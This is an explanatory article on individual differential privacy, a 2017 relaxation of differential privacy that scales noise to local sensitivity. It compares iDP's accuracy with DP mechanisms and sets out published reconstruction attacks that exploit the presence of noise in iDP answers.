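# Individual differential privacy: the 2017 proposal by Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Megías

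## Differential privacy and how it sets the amount of noise

Individual differential privacy (iDP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for organizations that answer statistical questions about personal data. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Individual Differential Privacy* for cases where the standard definition, differential privacy (DP), makes the answers too inaccurate to use. DP compares every possible pair of data sets that differ in one person's record, while iDP compares only the data set the organization actually holds with those one record away from it. The organization can therefore add much less random noise to its answers. Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that each individual still keeps the full protection of DP. Protivash and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, developed attacks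 on iDP and similar definitions. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how DP sets the amount of noise.

### Queries, attackers and an informal promise

A trusted data controller holds a data set with one record per person. Analysts send queries, such as how many patients smoke or what the median income is, and the controller returns answers but never the records.

Exact answers are still unsafe. An analyst who asks for the total salary of a firm's 40 employees, and then for the total without the newest one, can subtract to get that person's salary. A little noise may not help much either. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that if analysts may ask as many counting queries as they like, an attacker can rebuild a data set of n records almost exactly unless the noise on each answer is at least of the order of √n. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) describe this result in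 *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced DP.

The attacker may also know a great deal already, from newspapers, medical studies or personal acquaintance. The most natural privacy goal, stated by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, is that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that attackers' outside knowledge makes this goal unattainable. In Dwork's counterexample, a person's exact height is sensitive, a database yields average heights by nationality, and an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker can then learn Gross's height with one query, even if Gross is not in the database, so no treatment of Gross's record could have prevented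 it.

Dwork therefore replaced the absolute goal with a relative one. Up to a small factor, any disclosure should be "just as likely whether or not the individual participates in the database". A disclosure can still harm a participant, but not because that person took part. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. Under DP, this is not a breach, because the attacker would have concluded the same from a study without Alice in it.

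### The formal definition

Two data sets are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. Let κ be a randomized function that takes a data set and returns a noisy answer. It satisfies ε-DP if, for all neighbor data sets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[κ(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[κ(D₂) ∈ S].

S can be any event that an attacker might care about, such as "the reported median is above 50". The data are fixed, so the probabilities come from the noise alone. The controller chooses ε, which bounds the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely on one data set as on its neighbor, and at ε = 1, no more than about 2.7 times. The bound holds in both directions because D₁ and D₂ can swap places. Some writers define neighbors as data sets that differ by the addition or removal of a record, but Soria-Comas and colleagues, like the examples below,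 change the value of one record instead.

A controller who returns exact answers satisfies the definition only for queries whose answer never varies. If the true answer is 15 on one data set and 16 on its neighbor, the output 15 has probability one on the first and zero on the second, and no finite ε can bound the ratio of these probabilities.

The definition makes no assumption about what the attacker knows. It holds even against someone who has both D₁ and D₂ in full and doesn't know which of them the controller holds. Dwork and colleagues cite a result by Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou that quantifies this protection. It applies if the records are independent and an attacker runs a statistical test on the released answer to decide between two claims about one person's record. If the test raises a false alarm with probability α, it detects the truth with probability at most exp(ε) · α.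 With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum detection rate is about 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits detection.

This is why the choice of ε matters in the arguments that follow. In *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases* (2025), Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues give 0.01 and 0.1 as safe values and regard anything above 1 as offering little real privacy.

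### Several answers, several people

If one answer satisfies ε₁-DP and a second, computed with fresh noise, satisfies ε₂-DP, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-DP. This property is called sequential composition. It holds because the first answer is at most exp(ε₁) times as likely on D₁ as on D₂, and the second at most exp(ε₂) times as likely, so the pair is at most exp(ε₁) · exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂) times as likely. The property also holds when an analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

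A controller can thus fix a total ε in advance and treat it as a privacy budget. A budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each, or one at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01. After that the controller must stop answering. Losses also add up across organizations. If two hospitals have some patients in common and each publishes results under ε-DP, those patients have a guarantee of only 2ε. Anything an analyst later computes from the published answers alone does not add to the loss.

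Differential privacy is defined for single records, but it also protects groups, though more weakly. Take data sets D₁ and D₃ that differ in two records, and let D₂ be a data set that differs from each of them in one. The inequality allows a factor of at most exp(ε) between D₁ and D₂, and the same between D₂ and D₃, so the factor between D₁ and D₃ is at most exp(2ε). By the same reasoning, the bound for a group of n people is exp(nε). At ε = 0.1 that is about 1.65 for a family of five and about 22,000 for a hundred people, which is practically no protection. Dwork did not consider this a defect, because statistical databases exist to provide aggregate information about large groups.

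The chain holds only because a single function κ satisfies the inequality for every pair in it, including pairs that do not contain the actual data set. iDP does not require the inequality to hold for those pairs, so it loses the direct guarantee for groups.

The same reasoning limits how small ε can usefully be. Any two data sets of n records are at most n steps apart, so if ε is much smaller than 1/n, the answers have nearly the same distribution whatever the data are, and an analyst can learn almost nothing from them.

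### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

How much noise does a given ε require? That depends on how far one person can move the answer. The global sensitivity of a query f, written Δf, is the largest change in its answer that one record can cause in any possible data set:

Δf = max |f(D₁) − f(D₂)|, over all neighbor data sets D₁ and D₂.

If the answer consists of several numbers, we add up the absolute changes. A count has global sensitivity 1 however many people the data set covers. The mean of n incomes between 0 and 100 has global sensitivity 100/n, which is tiny for large n. The maximum income has global sensitivity 100, because one person with an income of 100 can raise the maximum from 0 to 100.

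The standard recipe is the Laplace mechanism. The controller computes the true answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density is exp(−|x|/b)/(2b): a peak at zero with exponentially falling tails on both sides. The scale b equals the average size of the noise, and about 95% of draws fall within 3b of zero. To satisfy ε-DP the controller sets

b = Δf/ε.

Laplace noise with scale b = Δf/ε satisfies ε-differential privacy. The density of an output z is proportional to exp(−|z − f(D)|/b). Replacing a data set with a neighbor shifts the center f(D) by at most Δf, so the density at any z changes by a factor of at most exp(Δf/b), which equals exp(ε) when b = Δf/ε.

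Proposition 1 of the preprint by Soria-Comas and colleagues mistakenly inverts the fraction that sets the amount of noise, writing it as ε/Δf. A sentence in Dwork's 2006 paper has the same inversion, although the theorem just before it implies Δf/ε. The inverted formula would give the most sensitive queries the least noise.

Noise calibrated to the global sensitivity can make an answer practically useless. For example, five people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17, in thousands, and possible incomes run from 0 to 100. The median is 15. The global sensitivity is the largest difference in the median between any two neighboring data sets. The data set {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} has a median of 0, and changing one of the zeros to 100 raises the median to 100. So Δf = 100, and at ε = 1 the noise has scale 100. The average error is then as large as the whole range of possible incomes, and the noise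 exceeds 50 in one direction or the other about three times in five.

Nothing about the actual five people entered that calculation. For them the median is fairly stable. If the person who earns 17 drops to 0, the median falls to 8, a change of 7; if the person who earns 5 rises to 100, it goes up to 16, a change of 1. No other single change moves it further than 7. This is the local sensitivity, the largest change that one record can cause starting from one given data set D:

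LS_f(D) = max |f(D′) − f(D)|, over all neighbors D′ of D.

Noise set by local sensitivity would have scale 7 at ε = 1. To get the same scale with global sensitivity, the controller would have to raise ε to about 14.3, which would allow a ratio of probabilities of up to roughly 1.6 million.

Unfortunately, noise set by local sensitivity alone does not satisfy DP, because the amount of noise then depends on the records and gives away something about them. The problem was familiar long before 2017. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a paper from 2007, described it and offered a repair. Their smooth sensitivity is an upper bound on local sensitivity that changes only slowly from one data set to the next:

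S(D) = max LS_f(y) · exp(−β · d(D, y)), over all data sets y,

where d(D, y) is the number of records in which D and y differ. Data sets with a high local sensitivity thus count for less the further away they are, and S changes by a factor of at most exp(β) between neighbors. That is slow enough for noise in proportion to S to satisfy DP, provided that β is small and the noise has the right shape. For pure ε-DP the shape must have heavy tails: the density may fall only like a power of the distance from zero, so very large errors are more common than under Laplace noise.

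Smooth sensitivity can greatly reduce the noise when the data set is large enough that changing a few records cannot make its local sensitivity high. For n incomes spread evenly over an interval of length 1, Nissim and colleagues calculate noise of about 1/(ε²n) for the median, where global sensitivity requires 1/ε. With a thousand people and ε = 1, that is a thousandth as much, ignoring constant factors. But smooth sensitivity does not help with the five incomes above. With a noise density that falls like the cube of the distance, Nissim and colleagues' theorem allows β = 1/8 at ε = 1. Changing two records can produce {5, 8, 15, 100, 100}, whose local sensitivity is 85, and 85 · exp(−2/8) is about 66. The theorem then requires multiplying by 8, which gives an average error of about 530, five times that of Laplace noise at global sensitivity.

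### The authors and their complaint

Jordi Soria-Comas, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and David Sánchez, who proposed iDP with David Megías, worked in 2017 at the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy of the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia. Megías worked at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Domingo-Ferrer's group specializes in statistical disclosure control, the methods statistical offices use to prepare personal data for publication. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, 2020) calls that tradition "utility-first". Since the 1970s, national statistical institutes have relied on experience to choose anonymization methods and settings that keep the data useful. DP belongs to the opposite, "privacy-first" approach, in which the controller fixes the guarantee beforehand and accepts whatever accuracy results.

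Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer had already shown in 2013 that the Laplace distribution is not the best possible noise for a given global sensitivity, and had constructed better distributions. With colleagues, they had also tried averaging similar records before adding noise. By 2017 they had concluded that DP was little used in practice, mainly because its answers were very inaccurate for all but a few well-behaved queries.

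Their later papers are blunter. In 2020 Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues pointed to companies that regained accuracy by raising ε, such as Apple, which reportedly used 6 in macOS and 14 in iOS 10. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, had called values as high as 14 pointless for privacy. In their 2025 paper, Soria-Comas and colleagues added the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau used ε = 39.9. In their view, the published data were still markedly less useful than those of earlier censuses. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that the loss of accuracy is unacceptable at small ε and the guarantee is meaningless at large ε.

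However, much of this evidence comes from collecting or releasing data about individual people, a use DP was not designed for. A query that returns one person's record has a sensitivity as wide as the domain, and DP is meant to add enough noise to hide the answer. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge that DP is better suited to interactive queries, and that no one has combined reasonable accuracy with a meaningful ε in any other setting. They also don't object to how DP treats averages over many people, which need only a little noise.

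The 2017 proposal is about interactive queries, so the census and Apple examples do little to support it. The argument for it relies on queries such as the median and the maximum, whose global sensitivity is the width of the whole domain, even though changing one person's data may have little effect on the result for the actual data set. A controller who holds the incomes 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17 can see that no one person moves the median by more than 7. The Laplace mechanism still requires noise scaled to the global sensitivity, which is 100 here, and Soria-Comas and colleagues considered this wasteful.

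## The definition, the guarantee claimed for it, and the accuracy gained

### Why one data set might be enough

Soria-Comas and colleagues start from Dwork's informal promise that a disclosure should be about equally likely whether or not a given person takes part. They imagine someone deciding whether to hand over a record, who wants to know if it could change what analysts learn. Once everyone has decided, the data controller holds one data set, D, and every answer comes from D. Each person in it therefore only needs to compare D with the neighboring data set in which their own record is changed. If every output is about equally likely on D and on each of its neighbors, nobody's record has made much difference.

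DP also compares pairs of data sets that do not include D, such as the pair that required noise of scale 100 for the median of the incomes 5, 8, 15, 16 and 17. Changing one person's record in the actual data could not produce either data set in that pair.

The controller can make the promise before anyone knows D, while people are still deciding whether to join, because by the time a query arrives the controller knows D and can choose the noise to suit it. This requires a controller whom everyone trusts with the records, as does DP for interactive queries. Soria-Comas and colleagues complain that standard DP forbids the controller to use this knowledge when setting the noise. That is a little too strong, since standard DP allows noise based on smooth sensitivity, which also depends on the actual data.

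### The definition

Definition 5 of the 2017 paper turns this argument into a condition. Given a data set D, a response mechanism κ satisfies ε-iDP if, for every neighbor D′ of D and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[κ(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[κ(D′) ∈ S]

and also

Pr[κ(D′) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[κ(D) ∈ S].

The first inequality sets an upper bound on the probability of any set of outputs on D, and the second sets a lower bound. DP needs only the upper bound, because that bound must hold with the two data sets in either order. In iDP, D is always the actual data set and D′ always a neighbor, so the definition has to state both the upper and lower bounds. With the upper bound alone and ε = 1, an output that is impossible on D could have a probability of up to 63% on a neighbor.

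The authors illustrate the definition with medians of zeros and ones. The median of {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} is 0, and it stays 0 whichever single record changes. The exact answer therefore has probability one on D and on all its neighbors, so the controller may release it without noise. The median of {0, 0, 0, 1, 1} is also 0, but changing one zero to a one makes it 1, so the controller must add noise. In a third example, 90 of 99 records are ones, so no single person can change the median and iDP allows an exact answer. DP still requires some randomness, because 99 records could also split into 49 and 50, where changing one record can change the median.

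Every mechanism that satisfies ε-DP also satisfies ε-iDP, whatever the actual data set is. The converse is false, so iDP is a relaxation of DP, though Soria-Comas and colleagues prefer to call it a more precise formalization of what DP was meant to achieve. They contrast it with relaxations such as (ε,δ)-DP, which adds a small margin δ to the right-hand side of the DP inequality, so that an output can occasionally reveal more than ε allows. Because iDP has no such margin, they claim that individuals keep the full protection of DP. The main dispute about iDP is whether this claim holds against an attacker who knows how the controller sets the noise.

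### Properties that iDP keeps

Sequential and parallel composition both hold for iDP, as they do for DP. In sequential composition, if one answer satisfies ε₁-iDP and another satisfies ε₂-iDP, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-iDP, so a controller can still use a privacy budget. The reasoning for DP still applies because the dataset D does not change between queries. In parallel composition, if a hospital answers one query about each ward with ε-iDP and no patient is in two wards, the answers together satisfy ε-iDP, because each record affects only one answer.

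Soria-Comas and colleagues also check two axioms that Daniel Kifer and Bing-Rong Lin proposed in 2010 as minimum requirements for any sensible privacy definition. The first, transformation invariance, requires that a protected answer stay safe under further processing that doesn't use the data again. This holds because each raw output is at most exp(ε) times as likely on D as on D′, and the same factor then limits anything computed from it. The second, the axiom of choice, requires that a controller who picks between two acceptable mechanisms by tossing a possibly biased coin still satisfy the definition. This holds because each output's probability is then a weighted average of two probabilities that both obey the bounds, so the average obeys them too.

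### The loss of group protection

DP protects groups through a chain of inequalities from D₁ to D₂ and from D₂ to D₃. Under iDP the controller adjusts the mechanism to the data. Let κ be the mechanism for D₁ and κ′ the one for D₂. The two inequalities are then

Pr[κ(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[κ(D₂) ∈ S],

Pr[κ′(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[κ′(D₃) ∈ S].

The first ends with κ(D₂) and the second begins with κ′(D₂). Their noise scales differ, so they are different distributions, and nothing links D₁ to D₃.

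Even two people can lose all protection this way. Suppose the data are {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} and two of the zeros belong to a married couple. An attacker knows the other three records and knows that the couple gave the same answer. If both spouses had answered 1, the data would have been {0, 0, 1, 1, 1}, with a median of 1, so an exact answer of 0 reveals what both of them said. Neither spouse could have prevented this alone, because changing one answer leaves the median at 0. Under DP at ε = 0.1, changing both spouses' answers could change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.22.

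Soria-Comas and colleagues deliberately give up group protection because, like Dwork, they regard learning about groups as the purpose of publishing statistics. That reasoning suits large populations better than couples and families, where a fact about the group is often true of each member.

The paper offers an optional version, (ε₁, …, εₙ)-group differential privacy (gDP), for controllers who want to protect groups. It applies the same two bounds to data sets that differ from D in i records, with εᵢ in place of ε. Setting εᵢ = i · ε gives groups in D the same bounds that DP gives them.

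The extra noise needed to protect groups depends on the data. For every group size i that the controller wants to protect, the scale of the Laplace noise must be at least the largest change that i people can cause, divided by εᵢ. Among the five incomes, one person can move the median by 7, two can move it by 10, and three can move it by 85. At ε = 1 these changes require scales of 7, 5 and about 28. Protecting pairs would therefore require no extra noise, while protecting groups of three would quadruple the scale.

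### Noise scaled to the local sensitivity

For numerical queries the recipe is the Laplace mechanism with local sensitivity in place of global sensitivity. The controller returns f(D) plus Laplace noise of scale

b = LS_f(D)/ε.

The proof is the same as for DP, with LS_f(D) in place of Δf. For every neighbor D′, f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most LS_f(D), so the density of any output changes by a factor of at most exp(LS_f(D)/b) = exp(ε) in either direction. If the local sensitivity is zero, f has the same value on D and all its neighbors, and the controller can release it exactly.

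The proof uses the noise scale b calculated from D for both D and its neighbor. A controller who held the neighbor would calculate a new scale. For the five incomes at ε = 1, the scale is 7. If the person who earns 5 earned 100 instead, the data would be {8, 15, 16, 17, 100}, with a median of 16 and a local sensitivity of 1. The proof compares noise of scale 7 around 15 with noise of scale 7 around 16, but a controller who held the changed data would add noise of scale 1 around 16. Definition 5 permits this comparison because it treats κ as one mechanism chosen for D.

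For queries with whole-number answers, the paper gives a discrete version in which the noise equals the integer i with probability (1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|i|, where α = exp(−ε/LS_f(D)). At ε = 1 and a local sensitivity of 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time.

### Accuracy in the 2017 paper

Soria-Comas and colleagues mainly compare iDP with DP based on smooth sensitivity, because global sensitivity is impractical for the median. They first set ε = 1 and assume that the local and smooth sensitivities both equal 1. This is the worst case for iDP in the comparison, because local sensitivity never exceeds smooth sensitivity. For DP they use noise with density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|^γ), where a larger γ means thinner tails. In 95% of cases, the iDP noise falls within ±3, while the DP noise falls within ±101.7 with γ = 2 and ±34.2 with γ = 3.

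They then simulated data sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 records from a uniform, a normal and an exponential distribution, and measured the average absolute error of the median for ε between 0.5 and 1. They used γ = 3 for DP after trying several values. iDP was clearly more accurate in all nine cases. With 10 records, the DP answers were so noisy that they typically fell outside the range of plausible medians. Smooth sensitivity requires bounded data, so for the normal and exponential samples they used each data set's smallest and largest values as the bounds. This favored DP, because a real controller would have to fix wider bounds without looking at the data.

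The maximum is harder for iDP because its local sensitivity still depends on the largest possible value. The highest of the five incomes is 17, but changing any of the others to 100 would raise the maximum by 83, so the local sensitivity is 83. Soria-Comas and colleagues suggest asking for the second-largest value instead, which is 16 and can't move by more than 1 when one income changes. At ε = 1, the controller can release it with noise of scale 1, compared with 83 for the maximum. The second-largest value is a good substitute unless one person is far above everyone else. Under smooth sensitivity, which also takes more distant data sets into account, this substitution doesn't remove the dependence on the bounds.

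For range counts, such as the number of people aged 30 to 39, iDP with this mechanism gains no accuracy, because the local sensitivity of a count equals its global sensitivity. It gains none for histograms either, and very little for means. For the mean of the five incomes, the local sensitivity is 19 and the global sensitivity is 20.

### How fair the comparison is

The 2017 comparison covers only methods that add noise to the true answer, and it requires pure ε-DP (δ = 0). Both restrictions favor iDP. One practical objection in the paper, that computing the median's smooth sensitivity takes time proportional to n², is also out of date, because the full version of Nissim and colleagues' paper contains an algorithm that takes about n log n steps.

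Pure DP with smooth sensitivity requires heavy-tailed noise, but Nissim and colleagues prove that Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε is enough for (ε,δ)-DP, where S is the smooth sensitivity. With ε and S equal to 1, this noise stays within ±6 in 95% of draws, an interval only twice as wide as the one for iDP.

However, the Laplace version makes the smooth sensitivity larger, because it requires a discount rate β of only about 0.034 at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, which gives distant data sets more weight. The heavy-tailed noise in the 2017 comparison, with γ = 3, allows β = 1/3. For 1,001 values spread evenly over a range, the local sensitivity of the median is one gap between adjacent values, and its smooth sensitivity is about 1.5 gaps at β = 1/3 and 11 at β = 0.034. Laplace noise has lighter tails, which remove the extreme errors, but its average error is about 22 gaps, compared with about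 18.5 for the heavy-tailed noise.

Later work found much better noise for pure DP. Bun and Steinke showed in *Average-Case Averages* (2019) that noise from Student's t-distribution works with smooth sensitivity. With three degrees of freedom and β = 1/8, their theorem gives an interval of ±7.3 under the same assumptions. Hladík and Tětek constructed a distribution in *Smooth Sensitivity Revisited* that gives an interval of ±5.4 at β = 1/3. The 2017 proposal predates both results, but a gap of 34 to 3 no longer describes the difference between DP and iDP.

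Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had already published the exponential mechanism in 2007. It selects an answer at random, with better answers more likely, instead of adding noise to the true one. For the median, the controller counts how many records would have to change to make a candidate value t the median, and gives t a weight of exp(−ε · count/2). One person can change any count by at most 1, so each weight, and the sum of the weights, changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). The probability of selecting t is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). This is pure ε-DP, yet the spread of the answers adapts to the data. Asi and Duchi (2020), in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*, call this use of the mechanism folklore, and prove that for the median it keeps ordinary statistical accuracy at much smaller ε than Laplace noise with smooth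 sensitivity does.

The exponential mechanism weakens one of the examples used to support iDP. In that example, 90 of the 99 records are ones, so 41 people would have to change their answers before the median became 0. DP does require masking here, as Soria-Comas and colleagues say, but at ε = 1 the mechanism returns the wrong median only about once in 800 million tries. At ε = 0.1 it returns the wrong median 11% of the time, so iDP keeps a real advantage in accuracy at the values of ε they consider safe.

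For the 1,001 evenly spread values, the average error at ε = 1 is about two gaps, compared with one for iDP. Durfee (2025), in *Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy*, refined the method to draw Laplace noise piece by piece, with a scale that depends on the data in each piece. The refined method satisfies full DP. For evenly spread values, its noise is Laplace noise with twice the scale of iDP, cut off at the ends of the range.

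The table summarizes the calculations for the median at ε = 1. The intervals assume a sensitivity of 1, and the errors are for the evenly spread values.

| Method | Guarantee | 95% interval | Average error, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, local sensitivity | iDP | ±3 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, γ = 2 | DP | ±101.7 | no finite average |
| Heavy-tailed noise, γ = 3 | DP | ±34.2 | 18.5 |
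| Laplace noise, smooth sensitivity | (ε,δ)-DP | ±6 | 22 |
| Student's t noise (Bun and Steinke) | DP | ±7.3 | 8.5 |
| Noise by Hladík and Tětek | DP | ±5.4 | 2.5 |
| Exponential mechanism | DP | does not add noise | 2 |

The exponential mechanism was also more accurate than smooth sensitivity in tests on real data. *Differentially Private Quantiles* (Gillenwater, Joseph and Kulesza, 2021) extended the mechanism to estimate several quantiles at once. Quantiles are values that divide the data by rank, such as the median or the cutoff for the top tenth. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) compared this version with noise based on smooth sensitivity. In one set of results, the exponential mechanism had a mean error of 919 at ε = 0.01, compared with 553,500 for smooth sensitivity. At ε = 1, the mean errors were 1,080 and 2,589, respectively.

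The exponential mechanism requires bounds on the data, although Gillenwater and colleagues found that loose bounds did little harm. *Differentially Private Simple Linear Regression* (2020) points out that the mechanism can also behave oddly when many values are concentrated near the median, because the intervals around the true answer are then so short that it seldom picks them.

Very small data sets are a bigger problem for the exponential mechanism. For the five incomes at ε = 1, it gives any value between 17 and 100 a count of only 3, and that range is so wide that 71% of the answers fall in it. The average error is 7 with iDP but about 32 with the exponential mechanism, hardly better than the 37 from picking a number between 0 and 100 at random.

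## How the noise level reveals the data

The main objection to iDP's noise predates iDP by ten years. When Nissim and colleagues introduced local sensitivity in 2007, they considered and rejected adding noise in proportion to it, because "the noise magnitude itself reveals information about the database". Their example compares the medians of two neighboring data sets in which every value is either zero or the largest possible value. In the first, the zeros outnumber the large values by three, so no single change can move the median. The controller therefore adds no noise, and the answer is certain to be zero. In the second, the zeros lead by only one, so a single change can move the median to the top of the range. The controller therefore adds noise, and the answer is almost certain not to be zero.

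Nissim and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise must depend very little on any one record, which smooth sensitivity achieves. Soria-Comas and colleagues repeat the example in their 2017 paper to explain why local sensitivity does not give DP, but they do not treat it as an objection to iDP.

### One answer, one record

Suppose a data set holds five yes-or-no answers, coded as ones and zeros. An attacker knows four of them, {0, 0, 0, 1}, and asks for the median under iDP. If the fifth answer is 0, the data are {0, 0, 0, 0, 1}, the local sensitivity is 0, and the controller returns exactly 0. If the fifth answer is 1, the data are {0, 0, 0, 1, 1}, the local sensitivity is 1, and the controller adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The result is a number like 0.83 or −2.41 and practically never exactly 0, so the attacker learns the fifth person's answer from a single query, whatever the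 value of ε.

The discrete version of the noise hides a little more, because it is sometimes zero. At ε = 1 it is zero 46% of the time, so the attacker would often overlook a 1. At ε = 0.1 it is zero only 5% of the time, and at ε = 0.01 only 0.5%. The attack therefore works better at stricter privacy settings. By contrast, under DP at ε = 0.1, the attacker would do barely better than chance.

The proof that this mechanism satisfies iDP is still correct, because it uses the actual data set's noise scale for the neighbors too. For {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} the controller uses a mechanism κ that adds no noise, and for {0, 0, 0, 1, 1} it uses a mechanism κ′ that adds noise of scale 1/ε. Each mechanism satisfies iDP for its own data set. But the attacker compares κ on the first data set with κ′ on the second, and iDP doesn't limit how much the resulting output distributions may differ.

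Soria-Comas and colleagues attribute iDP's loss of the direct guarantee for groups to this mismatch between κ and κ′. The mismatch also removes the protection of single people, because someone deciding whether to hand over a record wants to know what analysts would see with and without it, and the controller would calculate the noise afresh in each case.

### Counting people by looking for noise

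*Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, by Prottay Protivash, John Durrell, Zeyu Ding, Danfeng Zhang and Daniel Kifer, presents a method that uses this weakness to recover whole data sets. The preprint appeared in 2022 and a journal version in 2024.

In every query, the attacker asks whether more than b records satisfy a certain condition. The true answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The condition can be any property of a record, such as an income of at least 1 and less than 10.

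Let c be the number of records that satisfy the condition. Changing one record changes c by at most 1, so it can change the answer only if c = b, where one more matching record would turn the 0 into a 1, or c = b + 1, where one fewer would turn the 1 into a 0. The local sensitivity is 1 in these two cases. For every other value of c it is 0, and the controller returns the exact answer.

The attacker asks for each query at a tiny ε, such as 10⁻¹⁰. Any noise then has a scale of ten billion, and nobody could mistake the result for an exact 0 or 1. Each answer narrows down c:

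| Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | c is at least b + 2 |
| Noisy | c is b or b + 1 |
| Exactly 0 | c is at most b − 1 |

An unprotected answer would show only whether c is above b. A noisy answer confines c to two adjacent values, b and b + 1, which no single unprotected answer can do unless c is near the end of its range. Protivash and colleagues therefore say that the iDP mechanism reveals more than no protection at all. That is slightly too strong, since a noisy answer does not distinguish b from b + 1, as an unprotected answer would.

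The attacker finds the exact count by varying b. Noise appears only at b = c − 1 and b = c, so if the answer is noisy at one threshold and exactly 0 at the next, c equals the lower of the two. An exact 1 means that b is too low and an exact 0 means that it is too high, so the attacker can use binary search, which takes about 16 queries for a data set of 45,000 people.

Protivash and colleagues illustrate the method with six incomes, 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18, and a total budget of ε = 0.01:

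1. The attacker asks whether more than three people have incomes from 1 up to 10. Two people do, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the controller returns exactly 0. The attacker concludes that the count is at most 2.
2. The attacker asks whether more than two people do. The count is now right at the threshold, and the controller returns something like 9450462192.887615. The attacker concludes that the count is 2 or 3.
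3. Together, the answers show that exactly two people have incomes in that range. The recorded cost is 2 · 10⁻¹⁰.
4. The attacker repeats this for smaller ranges, such as 1 to 5 and 5 to 10, and keeps dividing them until each is one cent wide.

The budget allows a hundred million such queries, far more than six incomes require.

This recovers every value in one column of the table and how many people have each value. The attacker then recovers a second column by including the first column's values in the query conditions. If the ages are 18, 18, 21, 21 and 30, the attacker next asks whether more than b of the 18-year-olds have a height in a given range, then does the same for the 21-year-olds and the 30-year-old. For the third column, the attacker groups people by both age and height, and continues this way until every record is recovered. The method works on any data set with at least two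 records.

### The test on bank records

Protivash and colleagues tried this attack on a public data set of 45,211 bank customers, with 17 attributes each. They compared the number of queries it needed under iDP with the number needed by a similar search using exact answers.

| Goal | Queries under iDP | Queries with exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a person is in the data | 2 | 1 |
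| Find one person's account balance (average) | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Find the rest of one person's record (average) | 131.2 | 131.2 |
| Recover all 45,211 records | 5,418,936 | 5,200,591 |

Recovering the whole table under iDP took only 4% more queries than with no protection. With ε set to 10⁻¹⁰ per query, the recorded total was about 0.0005. If that total were a DP guarantee, no set of answers could be more than 1.0005 times as likely on one data set as on its neighbor. The attacker could have reduced the total tenfold by using 10⁻¹¹ per query.

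Attacking a single person takes far less effort. To check whether someone is in the data, the attacker needs a combination of attributes unique to that person. The count is then 0 or 1. Protivash and colleagues query thresholds 0 and 1 to find out which, but threshold 1 alone is enough, because the controller returns exactly 0 if the person is absent and a noisy number if the person is present. In a data set of HIV patients, a noisy answer would disclose the person's diagnosis.

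For the account balances, they assumed that the attacker knew a customer's age, marital status, education, type of job and whether the customer had a housing loan. These five facts singled out 1,815 people, and about 30 queries per person were then enough to find the exact balance. So, at least with the mechanism recommended in 2017, iDP does not protect individuals against the disclosure of their attributes as well as DP does, although Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez still claimed in 2025 that it does.

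Other reconstruction attacks rely on answers close to the truth. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites a textbook rule that too many overly accurate answers destroy privacy. DP limits such answers because they use up the privacy budget. The attack on iDP works even though the noisy answers are wrong by billions, because the attacker only needs to see that they are noisy.

### Possible defenses

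Keeping the noise scale secret does not prevent the attack, because an attacker can tell from the answers whether the local sensitivity is 0 or 1. According to Protivash and colleagues, readers had often taken the 2007 warning as advice against publishing the local sensitivity.

If the controller rounds answers to the nearest whole number, a noisy answer at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ comes out as 0 or 1 less than once in five billion tries. The controller could instead round every answer to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, which effectively makes a noisy answer a coin toss. The attacker can then ask the same question 15 times, using a fifteenth of the budget each time. If all the answers agree, there was probably no noise. The chance that 15 coin tosses agree is 2 · 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 16,000, not below 10⁻¹⁰ as the preprint states, and would cause many mistakes over millions of queries. With 35 repeats, the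 chance falls below 10⁻¹⁰, and the recorded ε stays the same because the attacker splits the same budget into smaller shares.

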